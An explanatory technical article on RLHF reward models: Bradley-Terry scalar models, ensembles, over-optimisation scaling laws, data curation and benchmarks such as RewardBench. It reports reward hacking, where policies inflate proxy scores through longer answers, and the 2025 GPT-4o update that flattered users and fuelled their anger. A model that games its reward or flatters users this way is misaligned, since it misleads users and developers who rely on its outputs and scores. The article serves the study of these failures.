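# Reward models for RLHF: scalar, ensemble and generative baselines, and whether distributional models beat them

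## What a reward model is and where it goes wrong

A reward model is a model trained to take a prompt and a response and return a score that stands in for a person's judgment of that response. Developers of language models need this substitute because training requires far more judgments than people could give by hand. Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits with the success of ChatGPT. Developers also use them to pick the best of several answers and to filter training data.

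Developers now combine RLHF with training on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics or code with unit tests. They often don't need a reward model for these tasks. Reward models matter most where no such checker exists, such as in judging whether an explanation is clear, a refusal was warranted, or a joke is funny.

### From human comparisons to a trained policy

RLHF starts from a pretrained language model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Supervised fine-tuning fixes this by training the model on prompts paired with good answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose recipe became standard, used on the order of 10,000 such examples, according to Lambert.

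To create a preference pair, an annotator sees one prompt with two responses and marks the better one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain that developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities like tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to imitate. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The annotator chose GPT-4's answer, which was more up to date but also longer, more polite and more hedged. The preference label doesn't show which of those qualities led to the choice.

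The developer then fits the reward model to the pairs. The usual method takes a pretrained language model and replaces the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the reward. Training pushes the reward for the chosen response above the reward for the rejected one. It normally uses the Bradley-Terry assumption that the probability of preferring one response to another is the sigmoid of the margin, the difference between their rewards. Since only this difference matters, a reward of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with the reward for another response to the same prompt.

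Finally, the developer optimises the policy, which is the name for the language model under training. The objective is:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a prompt, y is a response sampled from the policy π, r is the reward model's score, and π_ref is the starting model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

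*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the known solution to this objective as π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the starting model produces two responses equally often, and the reward model scores one of them one point higher. With β = 1, the optimal policy produces that response 2.7 times as often as the other. With β = 0.1, it does so about 22,000 times as often. The policy favors the response by the same factor even if the reward model gave the extra point by mistake.

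Four methods appear often in this literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses, compares each one's reward with the prediction of a second learned network, and changes the policy in small, capped steps. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces the second network's prediction with the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for a group of responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, using a loss derived from the objective above, with no separate reward model. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy's weights.

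### Reward hacking: the case of length

Reward hacking occurs when the reward model's score rises but real quality stays the same or falls. The best-measured example is length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. On WebGPT, which contains human-labeled long answers to open questions, the average output grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words).

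Longer answers might just be better answers. One study measured how much of the reward gain came from something other than length by sorting outputs into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after training within each bin. Only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD, a dataset of synthetic dialogues, and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only closeness to a target length. On two of the three datasets, this worked about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons. On WebGPT, the length-trained policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges were themselves language models and may also favour length, but that can't fully explain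 the result. When the researchers drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, it was longer than the length-trained policy's answers but won only 48% of the time. They suspect that the KL penalty rules out padding and repetition, so a policy trained to write more ends up writing more descriptively.

Something similar happened in a deployed product on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early diagnosis that several changes, including a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update had looked good in offline evaluations and in a trial with a small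 group of users.

### The proxy rises while the gold score peaks and falls

Measuring over-optimisation properly takes a huge number of human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, a method much of the field has since copied. They used the gold model to label 100,000 preference pairs and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

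As the proxy score kept climbing, the gold score rose with it for a while, peaked, and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score is d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), and all the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the fitted form is d(a − b·log d), which bends downward more slowly. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the peak came later and was higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, then checked it at N up to 60,000, which tested it well beyond the range used to choose it.

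Methods without an explicit reward model also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty didn't solve the problem in their runs. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

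More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They conclude that the achievable gain grows like the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Over this 500-fold increase in comparisons, the square root of the logarithm grows by about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost equally well with the smallest proxy, so the exact curve is uncertain, but both curves flatten early. This suggests letting the KL budget grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The experiments used best-of-N sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses, with no policy training or human labels.

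If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, but more slowly, because some responses would score highly only through lucky noise. If the noise varied as much as the gold reward, for example, half of every proxy gain would be real. The gold score fell instead, so Gao and colleagues infer that either the noise has a different shape or something other than noise is at work. One plausible explanation is that the proxy's errors get worse as the policy moves towards responses unlike those in the preference data. This is the main reason for wanting a reward model that can flag unfamiliar responses. Hahami and colleagues argue for lowering the reward where it is uncertain.

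### Two reasons for a reward to be uncertain

Aleatoric uncertainty is spread that comes from the preferences themselves, so more data does not remove it. For example, if half the annotators like a joke, asking a thousand more people will leave the split roughly the same.

A reward model will score answers to a question about tenancy law in a language absent from its training data, even though no training example bears on the case. Lawyers who speak the language might agree completely on which of two answers is right. The model's uncertainty is epistemic because it comes from missing data, and a few hundred good labels might remove most of it.

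The distinction determines what a developer should do. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty-aware reward models, lists the main uses researchers have found for reward uncertainty: penalising uncertain rewards during policy training, filtering out uncertain samples, and choosing which pairs to send to annotators. More labels would help a lot with the legal question but would mostly be wasted on the joke. Likewise, a penalty on the legal answer guards against reward hacking, but a penalty on the joke just steers the policy away from anything divisive, which is a different goal that some developers may have.

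A scalar reward model does carry some information here. If it gives the joke and a plain reply nearly equal rewards, it correctly predicts a preference close to 50%. But the two legal answers might also get nearly equal rewards, or very different ones, because the score doesn't reflect how much data it is based on.

Predicting a variance along with the score does not automatically help with this. Both *RewardUQ* and *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, classify the variance a reward model predicts for a response as aleatoric. For epistemic uncertainty, they point to other tools, such as disagreement within an ensemble or a probability distribution over the reward model's weights.

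### Four kinds of model and three claims

A scalar reward model outputs one number per response. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, or of several output heads on one backbone (the pretrained language model they share). A generative judge is a language model that writes its evaluation as text, from which the developer extracts a score or verdict. A distributional reward model outputs a probability distribution over rewards for each response.

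Advocates of distributional models tend to promise several things at once. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), which presents one such model, reports competitive reward modelling, sound estimates of both kinds of uncertainty, and less reward hacking with a better final policy. The case for distributional models rests on three separate claims:

- They rank responses more accurately, giving the chosen response in a preference pair the higher reward more often than a comparable scalar model does.
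- Their uncertainty tracks their errors, so that they are wrong more often where the predicted spread is wide.
- Policies trained or filtered with them turn out better, in the eyes of people or of a gold reward model.

Evidence that a reward model predicts the spread of scores well, ranks responses accurately or produces a good policy is only weak evidence that it does the other two. Ranking two responses usually means comparing their average scores, so a model could predict the spread very well without ranking any better. Accurate ranking doesn't guarantee a good policy either. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cautions that a reward model's accuracy may not match its performance in selection or training.

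An uncertainty estimate that works on a fixed test set can still fail in training if optimisation finds a fault in the reward model that the predicted spread does not cover. A bias towards long answers may be one such fault. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tracked response length during training and found that responses approached the maximum length the model could generate, both under plain PPO and under an ensemble with a penalty for disagreement between its members. If every member scores long answers highly, the members do not disagree and the penalty has no effect.

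## Bradley-Terry scalar reward models

Researchers usually compare a new kind of reward model with a scalar one. In a scalar model, the single-output layer that replaces the language model's word-prediction layer computes the reward for response y to prompt x as:

r(x, y) = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state (the list of numbers the network has computed) at the last token of the response, and w and b are learned weights. Developers compute the score from the last token because these networks process text from left to right, so only that position can reflect the whole response.

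In Llama 7B, h has 4,096 entries, according to Liu, Shi and Sun, so the new layer adds about four thousand weights to a network of seven billion. The reward model's information about quality therefore comes almost entirely from the backbone, which developers usually keep training along with the new layer. In a typical example, *CRISP* (2026), a paper on scoring cultural propriety, adds a randomly initialised output layer to Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, then trains all the weights in two passes over the data, using batches of 32 preference pairs.

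### From the likelihood to the loss

The Bradley-Terry model dates from 1952 and applies to any kind of contest. Each competitor has a positive strength s, and A beats B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B), so a competitor three times as strong wins three times out of four. Reward modelling writes the strength as e^r, which is positive for any reward r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) gives the sigmoid, written σ:

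P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

If the annotators' choices are independent, the probability of a whole dataset is the product of these terms, one for each preference pair. Training looks for the weights that make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum, so each pair contributes:

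loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The Bradley-Terry model is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two rewards (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.5 and the rejected one 1.5. The margin is 1, so the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If training widens the margin to 2, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The last column below shows how strongly a pair pushes the margin up, measured by the size of the loss's slope, which equals one minus the probability.

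| Margin | Probability of the annotator's choice | Loss | Push on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Training updates are largest for pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes them as largest for pairs with similar scores. These large updates are useful when the label is right. But if an annotator mislabels an easy pair, that label produces a larger update than almost any correct label in the batch, which is one reason to expect clean data to matter.

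The loss also never reaches zero, so training on a pair the model already ranks correctly still widens the margin a little. A model trained on the same pairs many times can therefore assign far too high a probability to those rankings.

### What a single score leaves undetermined

Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any margin, so the probabilities and the loss stay the same. This holds even if the constant differs between prompts. The weight b in the formula above is an example. It cancels out of every margin, so its gradient under the preference loss is zero.

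The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so it does not determine a zero point. Filtering training data by keeping every response above a fixed score therefore relies on an arbitrary zero point. Two reward models can also predict the same preferences while one scores a response −4 and the other scores it 9, so a gap between their scores does not necessarily indicate uncertainty.

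This problem mostly doesn't affect policy training. Adding a constant to the rewards for one prompt multiplies the weight of every response to that prompt by the same factor, so the optimal policy stays the same. GRPO also removes the constant when it subtracts the group's average reward. DPO depends on this cancellation. Liu, Shi and Sun show that its derivation produces an intractable sum over all possible responses to each prompt, which cancels because both responses in a pair share it.

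The difference between two Bradley-Terry rewards expresses uncertainty about which response people will prefer. A margin of 1, for example, predicts that about 27% of choices will favor the lower-scored response. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that collapsing the reward to one number erases disagreement and uncertainty, which goes too far for a pair of responses. Researchers can also check these predictions against actual choices. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) does this with the Bradley-Terry models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a benchmark that mostly asks a reward model to find the one correct response among four. It converts each response's score r into a probability of being the best response, by dividing e^r by the sum of e^r over all four, and measures how well calibrated these probabilities are. It had to leave out two distributional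 models trained by quantile regression because their outputs can't be interpreted this way.

A scalar model outputs a reward for each response but no separate confidence estimate, so a developer who wants to lower doubtful rewards during policy training can't tell from the output which ones are doubtful.

### What the formula assumes, and what breaks

The formula assumes that all annotators share one reward. Wang, He and colleagues, citing a 2024 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues, note that when annotators don't, Bradley-Terry training amounts to a Borda count, which ranks an option by how often it wins against the others and ignores how strongly people feel. If 60% of users slightly prefer a blunt answer about a diagnosis and 40% find it deeply distressing, the fitted margin is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, in favour of the blunt answer. The margin would be the same if the 40% merely found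 the answer a bit cold.

The model also assumes that preferences are transitive, because reward margins add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this assumption among the model's limitations because people's preferences are not transitive. But a group can violate the assumption even if each member is consistent. If one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. No set of scalar rewards can reproduce that cycle. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, even though two of the three annotators agree on each one.

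The remaining assumption is that the noise in people's choices depends only on the margin. A margin of 1 gives a 73% chance of choosing the higher-scored response, whether the annotator is a specialist or someone rushing. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a common fix, which is to multiply the margin by a reliability factor for each annotator. With a margin of 1, a factor of 2 raises that chance to 88%, and a factor of 0.5 lowers it to 62%. Without this factor, fitting the model to unreliable labels shrinks the margins. If careless annotators labelled most of the medical prompts, the medical margins will be too small, and the KL penalty will then hold the policy back most on those prompts. One factor per person may not be enough, since the same annotator can be reliable on some topics and poor on others, so newer models let the factor vary with the type of prompt.

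One can read a scalar Bradley-Terry model as a distributional model in which every response has the same spread. Suppose an annotator perceives each response's quality as its reward plus a random error, and picks the response that seems better. If the errors are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the exact probability of each choice. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) likewise derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a more general probabilistic reward model.

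*From Approximation to Emergence* treats Bradley-Terry as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, without claiming that human values are one number. An approximation may be enough for ranking when one response is plainly better, but it is less likely to be enough on contested prompts, where the assumptions fail most often.

Another weakness comes more from the training data than from the formula. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that if the chosen responses in a dataset tend to be detailed or polite, training may raise the reward for detail and politeness everywhere, even for prompts where neither is relevant. A distributional model trained on the same pairs would be exposed to the same correlation.

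### Regression on attribute ratings

Some scalar models learn from ratings that annotators gave to each response separately, rather than from comparisons. *HelpSteer* (2023) released 37,000 samples with ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), uses a scale from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, 4 means the response fully meets the spirit of the request, 2 means it helps partially but misses the overall goal, and 0 means it is no use at all. HelpSteer2 has 10,679 prompts with two responses each, according to *Steerable Pluralism* (2025).

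Ratings fix the zero point that comparisons leave open, because a 3 is supposed to mean "mostly helpful" for any prompt. They also record how far apart two responses are. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2024) notes that when developers convert ratings into preference pairs, a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

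ArmoRM starts from an existing Bradley-Terry reward model built on Llama 3 8B. The backbone stays frozen, and 19 outputs, one for each attribute found across eight rating datasets, replace the original single output. Because only this last layer needed training, it could be fitted by least squares with ordinary linear regression software on a CPU.

Most of the 19 attributes rose with verbosity, so any positive combination of them would favour long answers. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute, choosing the multiple so that the corrected attribute had zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. This removes the correlation on that dataset, but it may return once a policy starts optimising the score.

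The last step combines the corrected attributes into one reward by taking a weighted sum. The weights depend on the prompt, because safety should count heavily for a question about explosives and hardly at all for a geometry problem. A small gating network reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to one. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained this network with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten preference datasets while keeping the rest of the model fixed. For any one prompt, the reward is a single linear layer on the hidden state, much like the w of an ordinary scalar model, but the layer's weights change from prompt to prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, therefore warns against describing ArmoRM by one fixed reward direction.

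ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the original RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone. Most of the gain came from reasoning (86.4 to 97.3) and hard chat prompts (65.1 to 76.8), while the score on easy chat fell slightly. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ArmoRM's design, because ArmoRM was also trained on rating and preference data. A 340-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 89.3 on the same benchmark.

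A squared-error regression predicts the average rating. If half the raters would give a response 4 and the other half 0, the best prediction is 2, the same as for a response that everyone rates 2. Several distributional models start from this setup but predict the distribution of ratings instead of the average. Wang, He and colleagues trained one of their two diffusion models on ArmoRM's 569,000 rated samples.

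### What better data achieved

In 2024, Skywork AI selected 80,000 preference pairs from public datasets and trained reward models that reached the top of RewardBench. It later removed 4,957 pairs that overlapped with the benchmark's prompts, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). Other developers copied the approach so widely that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or very similar training data, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025). Several teams changed the loss or architecture of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, in some cases to predict distributions, but none of the resulting models beat the original on average across newer benchmarks.

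Liu, Zeng and colleagues concluded that the data was the bottleneck. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and set out to find the good ones, beginning with the earlier 80,000. Human annotators checked labels under a strict protocol that required a search engine for factual claims and had a language model run any code. Then came eight rounds of the same cycle:

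1. Train a Bradley-Terry model on the pairs labelled so far.
2. Find the human-checked pairs that it gets wrong or is unsure about.
3. Retrieve up to eight similar pairs for each of these from the unchecked pool.
4. Have several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt.

This produced about a million pairs. A second stage processed the remaining tens of millions automatically. It kept pairs whose labels agreed with the best reward model so far and had language models judge the others. Another filter used a separate reward model trained only on human-checked labels. After filtering, 26 million pairs remained.

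The eight resulting models have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and use only the Bradley-Terry loss. The main one, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, averages 85.8 across seven benchmarks, while Skywork's earlier model with the same backbone averages 69.1. This gain of almost 17 points is strong evidence that data had been limiting scalar models. Even the 1.7-billion-parameter version averages 75.2, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters.

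In a test on an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the starting model, while training on 290,000 curated pairs produced a model that passed the previous best open one. Labels from language models working without human examples raised the score by 0.1 points in a single round, compared with 2.3 points for human curation.

The annotation procedure also affected the score. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average score by 0.4 points, which is within the 0.6-point variation between the subsets they labelled. The gain was 1.1 points with notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 points with the full protocol, which included search engines and other tools.

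Liu, Zeng and colleagues also tried reversing the labels of discarded pairs and adding them back. This experimental version averages 88.6, so a good share of the discarded public labels were probably reversed to begin with. The loss is largest when the model scores the rejected response far above the chosen one, so such errors would harm training out of proportion to their number.

### Base model, data mixture and epochs

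Most published reward models differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what helped. In *REWARDBENCH 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 Bradley-Terry models under controlled conditions, varying the learning rate, the number of epochs (passes through the data), the base model and the preference data. The two data mixtures were 270,000 pairs from the Tulu 3 project, labelled by GPT-4o, and 80,000 pairs from Skywork. The table gives the average RewardBench 2 score of the best model for each combination.

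| Base model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |

The smaller Skywork set beats the larger Tulu set in every row, and combining them beats either alone. With the Tulu base model, the reward model scores 93.7 at spotting off-topic answers when trained on Skywork data and 71.3 when trained on Tulu data, but Tulu data leads on factual accuracy, 74.3 to 62.9.

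A base model's earlier training also makes a large difference. The best score with both datasets was 64.9 starting from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and 72.8 starting from the Instruct version, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters added only 3.3 points more. Specific skills also seem to carry over. Qwen models are strong at math, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama one on the math part of the benchmark.

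Reward models also inherit their base model's preferences to a small extent. When Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, each family of reward models ranked its own base model's outputs higher than other families did.

Developers had generally trained reward models for one epoch to avoid overfitting, but eight of the 18 best models that Malik and colleagues list were trained for two. This shows that a second epoch is often harmless and sometimes useful, but not how much it helps. Each score in the table is also from the best of several runs, chosen by their scores on the same benchmark, so differences of about a point mean little.

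### The strongest scalar models in 2026

Skywork-Reward-V2, released in July 2025, still ranks first among scalar models in comparisons published through September 2026. In June 2026, *Skill-RM* (2026) listed the 8-billion-parameter Llama version as the best scalar model on average across three benchmarks. In September, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) had the experimental version at the top of its RM-Bench table. However, each paper includes only selected rivals, and leading laboratories rarely publish their reward models, so stronger scalar models may well exist.

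The table shows scores on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. RM-Bench tests whether a model can judge substance when style varies, and JudgeBench uses difficult questions in areas such as mathematics and coding.

| Scalar model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B, with reversed pairs | 86.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
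| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8 | 64.7 | 62.9 |
| ArmoRM, Llama 3 8B | 66.5 | 69.2 | 59.7 |

The Llama and Qwen3 versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 were trained on the same 26 million preference pairs, but their RM-Bench scores differ by 10 points. The choice of backbone greatly affects performance, even with very good data.

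The biggest improvement is on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer. Skywork's earlier 8-billion-parameter model got 49.3% of these pairs right, about chance, and the new one gets 86.5%. *Patterning in Practice* trained a different model, Gemma 2 9B, on the old Skywork data and got 42.4%, worse than chance. Since the new models kept the Bradley-Terry loss, at least this kind of style bias came largely from the data.

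*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system without a trained reward model. It combines checklists written for each prompt, an overall grade from a language model, and code that checks explicit constraints such as length. The system scores slightly higher than the standard Llama version on RewardBench 2 (85.1 vs. 84.1) but lower on RM-Bench (91.1 vs. 92.8), and it scores below the experimental Skywork version on both.

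Scalar models also remain much faster to run. *RLBFF* (2025) presents a scalar model that scores responses against a principle the user chooses. The model scores 83.6 on RM-Bench and 76.3 on JudgeBench. It takes less than a tenth of a second per task, while the generative judges in the same comparison take more than a hundred times as long.

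## How reward models are tested and what the scores predict

Developers used to test a reward model on held-out pairs from existing preference datasets. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) reports that annotators disagree so often in those datasets that accuracy is at most 60 to 70%. Its benchmark uses pairs in which one response is better for a checkable reason, such as a bug or a false statement in the other.

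### RewardBench

RewardBench has 2,985 preference pairs. The reward model scores the two responses separately and wins the pair if the chosen one gets the higher score, so random scoring wins 50% of the time. The pairs fall into four sections:

- Chat (358 pairs) sets a good answer against a clearly weaker one, for example GPT-4 Turbo against a 7-billion-parameter model.
- Chat hard (456 pairs) has trick questions, and polished responses that answer a slightly different prompt.
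- Safety (740 pairs) rewards refusing dangerous requests, and also rewards answering harmless ones that contain an alarming word.
- Reasoning (1,431 pairs) sets correct code against buggy code and correct math solutions against wrong ones.

The overall score averages the section scores, so a chat pair counts about four times as much as a reasoning pair. The 2024 paper also included older preference test sets at half weight.

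The easy parts left little room for improvement almost from the start. By mid-2024 one model had scored 99.4% on chat, with two wrong pairs out of 358. ArmoRM had the highest overall score at that time, 89.0. A score of 95.0 was reported for INF-ORM later that year, and Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which collects published results, lists 97.8 for the experimental version of Skywork-Reward-V2.

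Some of the leading models were also trained on prompts from RewardBench. The 80,000 pairs Skywork released in 2024 included prompts made with Magpie, a method that gives a language model an empty chat template and has it generate the user's question. Llama 3.1 405B had generated questions that were already in RewardBench. Lambert's note *MagPie RewardBench Contamination* suggests that Meta had probably trained Llama on some of them.

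*Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports 5,402 prompts that overlap with RewardBench in the first version of its data and 445 in the cleaned version. When Skywork retrained its models on the cleaned data with the same settings, their scores went up, so the overlap doesn't explain their top ranking. But the cleaning was incomplete, since 460 RewardBench prompts still share a run of more than seven words with the cleaned data, down from 673.

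### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in 2025 and presented it at ICLR in 2026. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions that people typed into chatbots. Malik and colleagues checked the prompts against 20 common evaluations and found no overlap.

In five of the six domains, each prompt comes with one correct response and three wrong ones. The reward model has to score the correct response highest, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. This is much harder than choosing between two responses, because a model that scored the correct response above each wrong one 90% of the time, independently, would get only 73% of prompts right (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark.

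| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response correct |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It has no factual errors, in the view of two language models |
| Precise instructions | 160 | It obeys a constraint that code can check, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the right answer, which a person has verified |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as a written rubric requires |
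| Focus | 495 | It answers the actual prompt, while the others answer an altered one |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several equally valid answers |

In the test of precise instructions, all four responses come from the same language model. If they came from different models, a reward model would have to rank an excellent answer that breaks the instruction against a dull one that follows it.

The ties domain has its own scoring. One of its prompts asks for a color of the rainbow and so has seven right answers. Part of the score depends on whether every right answer outscores every wrong one, and the rest on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored right answers. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 4.0, "green" 3.0 and the wrong answer "brown" 2.8. The order is correct, but the gap between "red" and "green" is 1.0, while the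 gap between "green" and "brown" is only 0.2. Training a policy on those rewards would reinforce the preference for "red" over "green" more than the preference for "green" over "brown".

The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 102 ties prompts together count as much as the 495 focus prompts.

### How far a score can move by chance

A different sample of prompts would have produced a different score. For an accuracy p measured on n prompts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the average of six domains it is:

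standard error = (1/6) · √(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE₆²)

The calculation below is for the 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model that Malik and colleagues trained on both data mixtures. The model averages 72.8, and the error for its ties score is approximate because that score isn't a plain accuracy.

| Domain | Prompts | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 74.3 | 2.0 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | 44.4 | 3.9 |
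| Math | 183 | 61.7 | 3.6 |
| Safety | 450 | 89.6 | 1.4 |
| Focus | 495 | 90.7 | 1.3 |
| Ties | 102 | 76.4 | 4.2 |
| Average | 1,865 | 72.8 | 1.2 |

The usual 95% range is about 2.4 points either side of the score. The three smallest domains contain 24% of the prompts but account for 86% of the variance.

The standard error of the gap between two models' scores would be 1.7 points if they answered separate sets of prompts. They answer the same prompts and often fail on the same ones, which makes the comparison more precise. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall to 1.2 points. A one-point gap would still be well within chance, and a two-point gap would be borderline. In Malik and colleagues' table of leading models, those ranked eighth to fifteenth all score between 75.3 and 76.7, so their order means very little.

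Researchers sometimes shrink the test further. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) omits the ties domain and sets aside 100 prompts from each of the others for development. That leaves 60 prompts for precise instructions, so the standard error for that domain is about six points. The paper's averages also cover only five domains, so they aren't comparable with official scores.

### What the other benchmarks add

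*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models can separate substance from style. It takes the chosen and rejected responses from the same strong language model, so a reward model can't score well by recognizing which response came from a stronger model. It also includes versions of both responses in different styles.

RMB, also from 2024, uses real users' prompts and includes choices among more than two responses. Its labels record which response a person or a language model preferred, whereas RewardBench 2 relies on correctness. These preference labels bring back some of the subjectivity that RewardBench tried to remove, but they also cover qualities that have no right answer. JudgeBench differs mainly in being more difficult.

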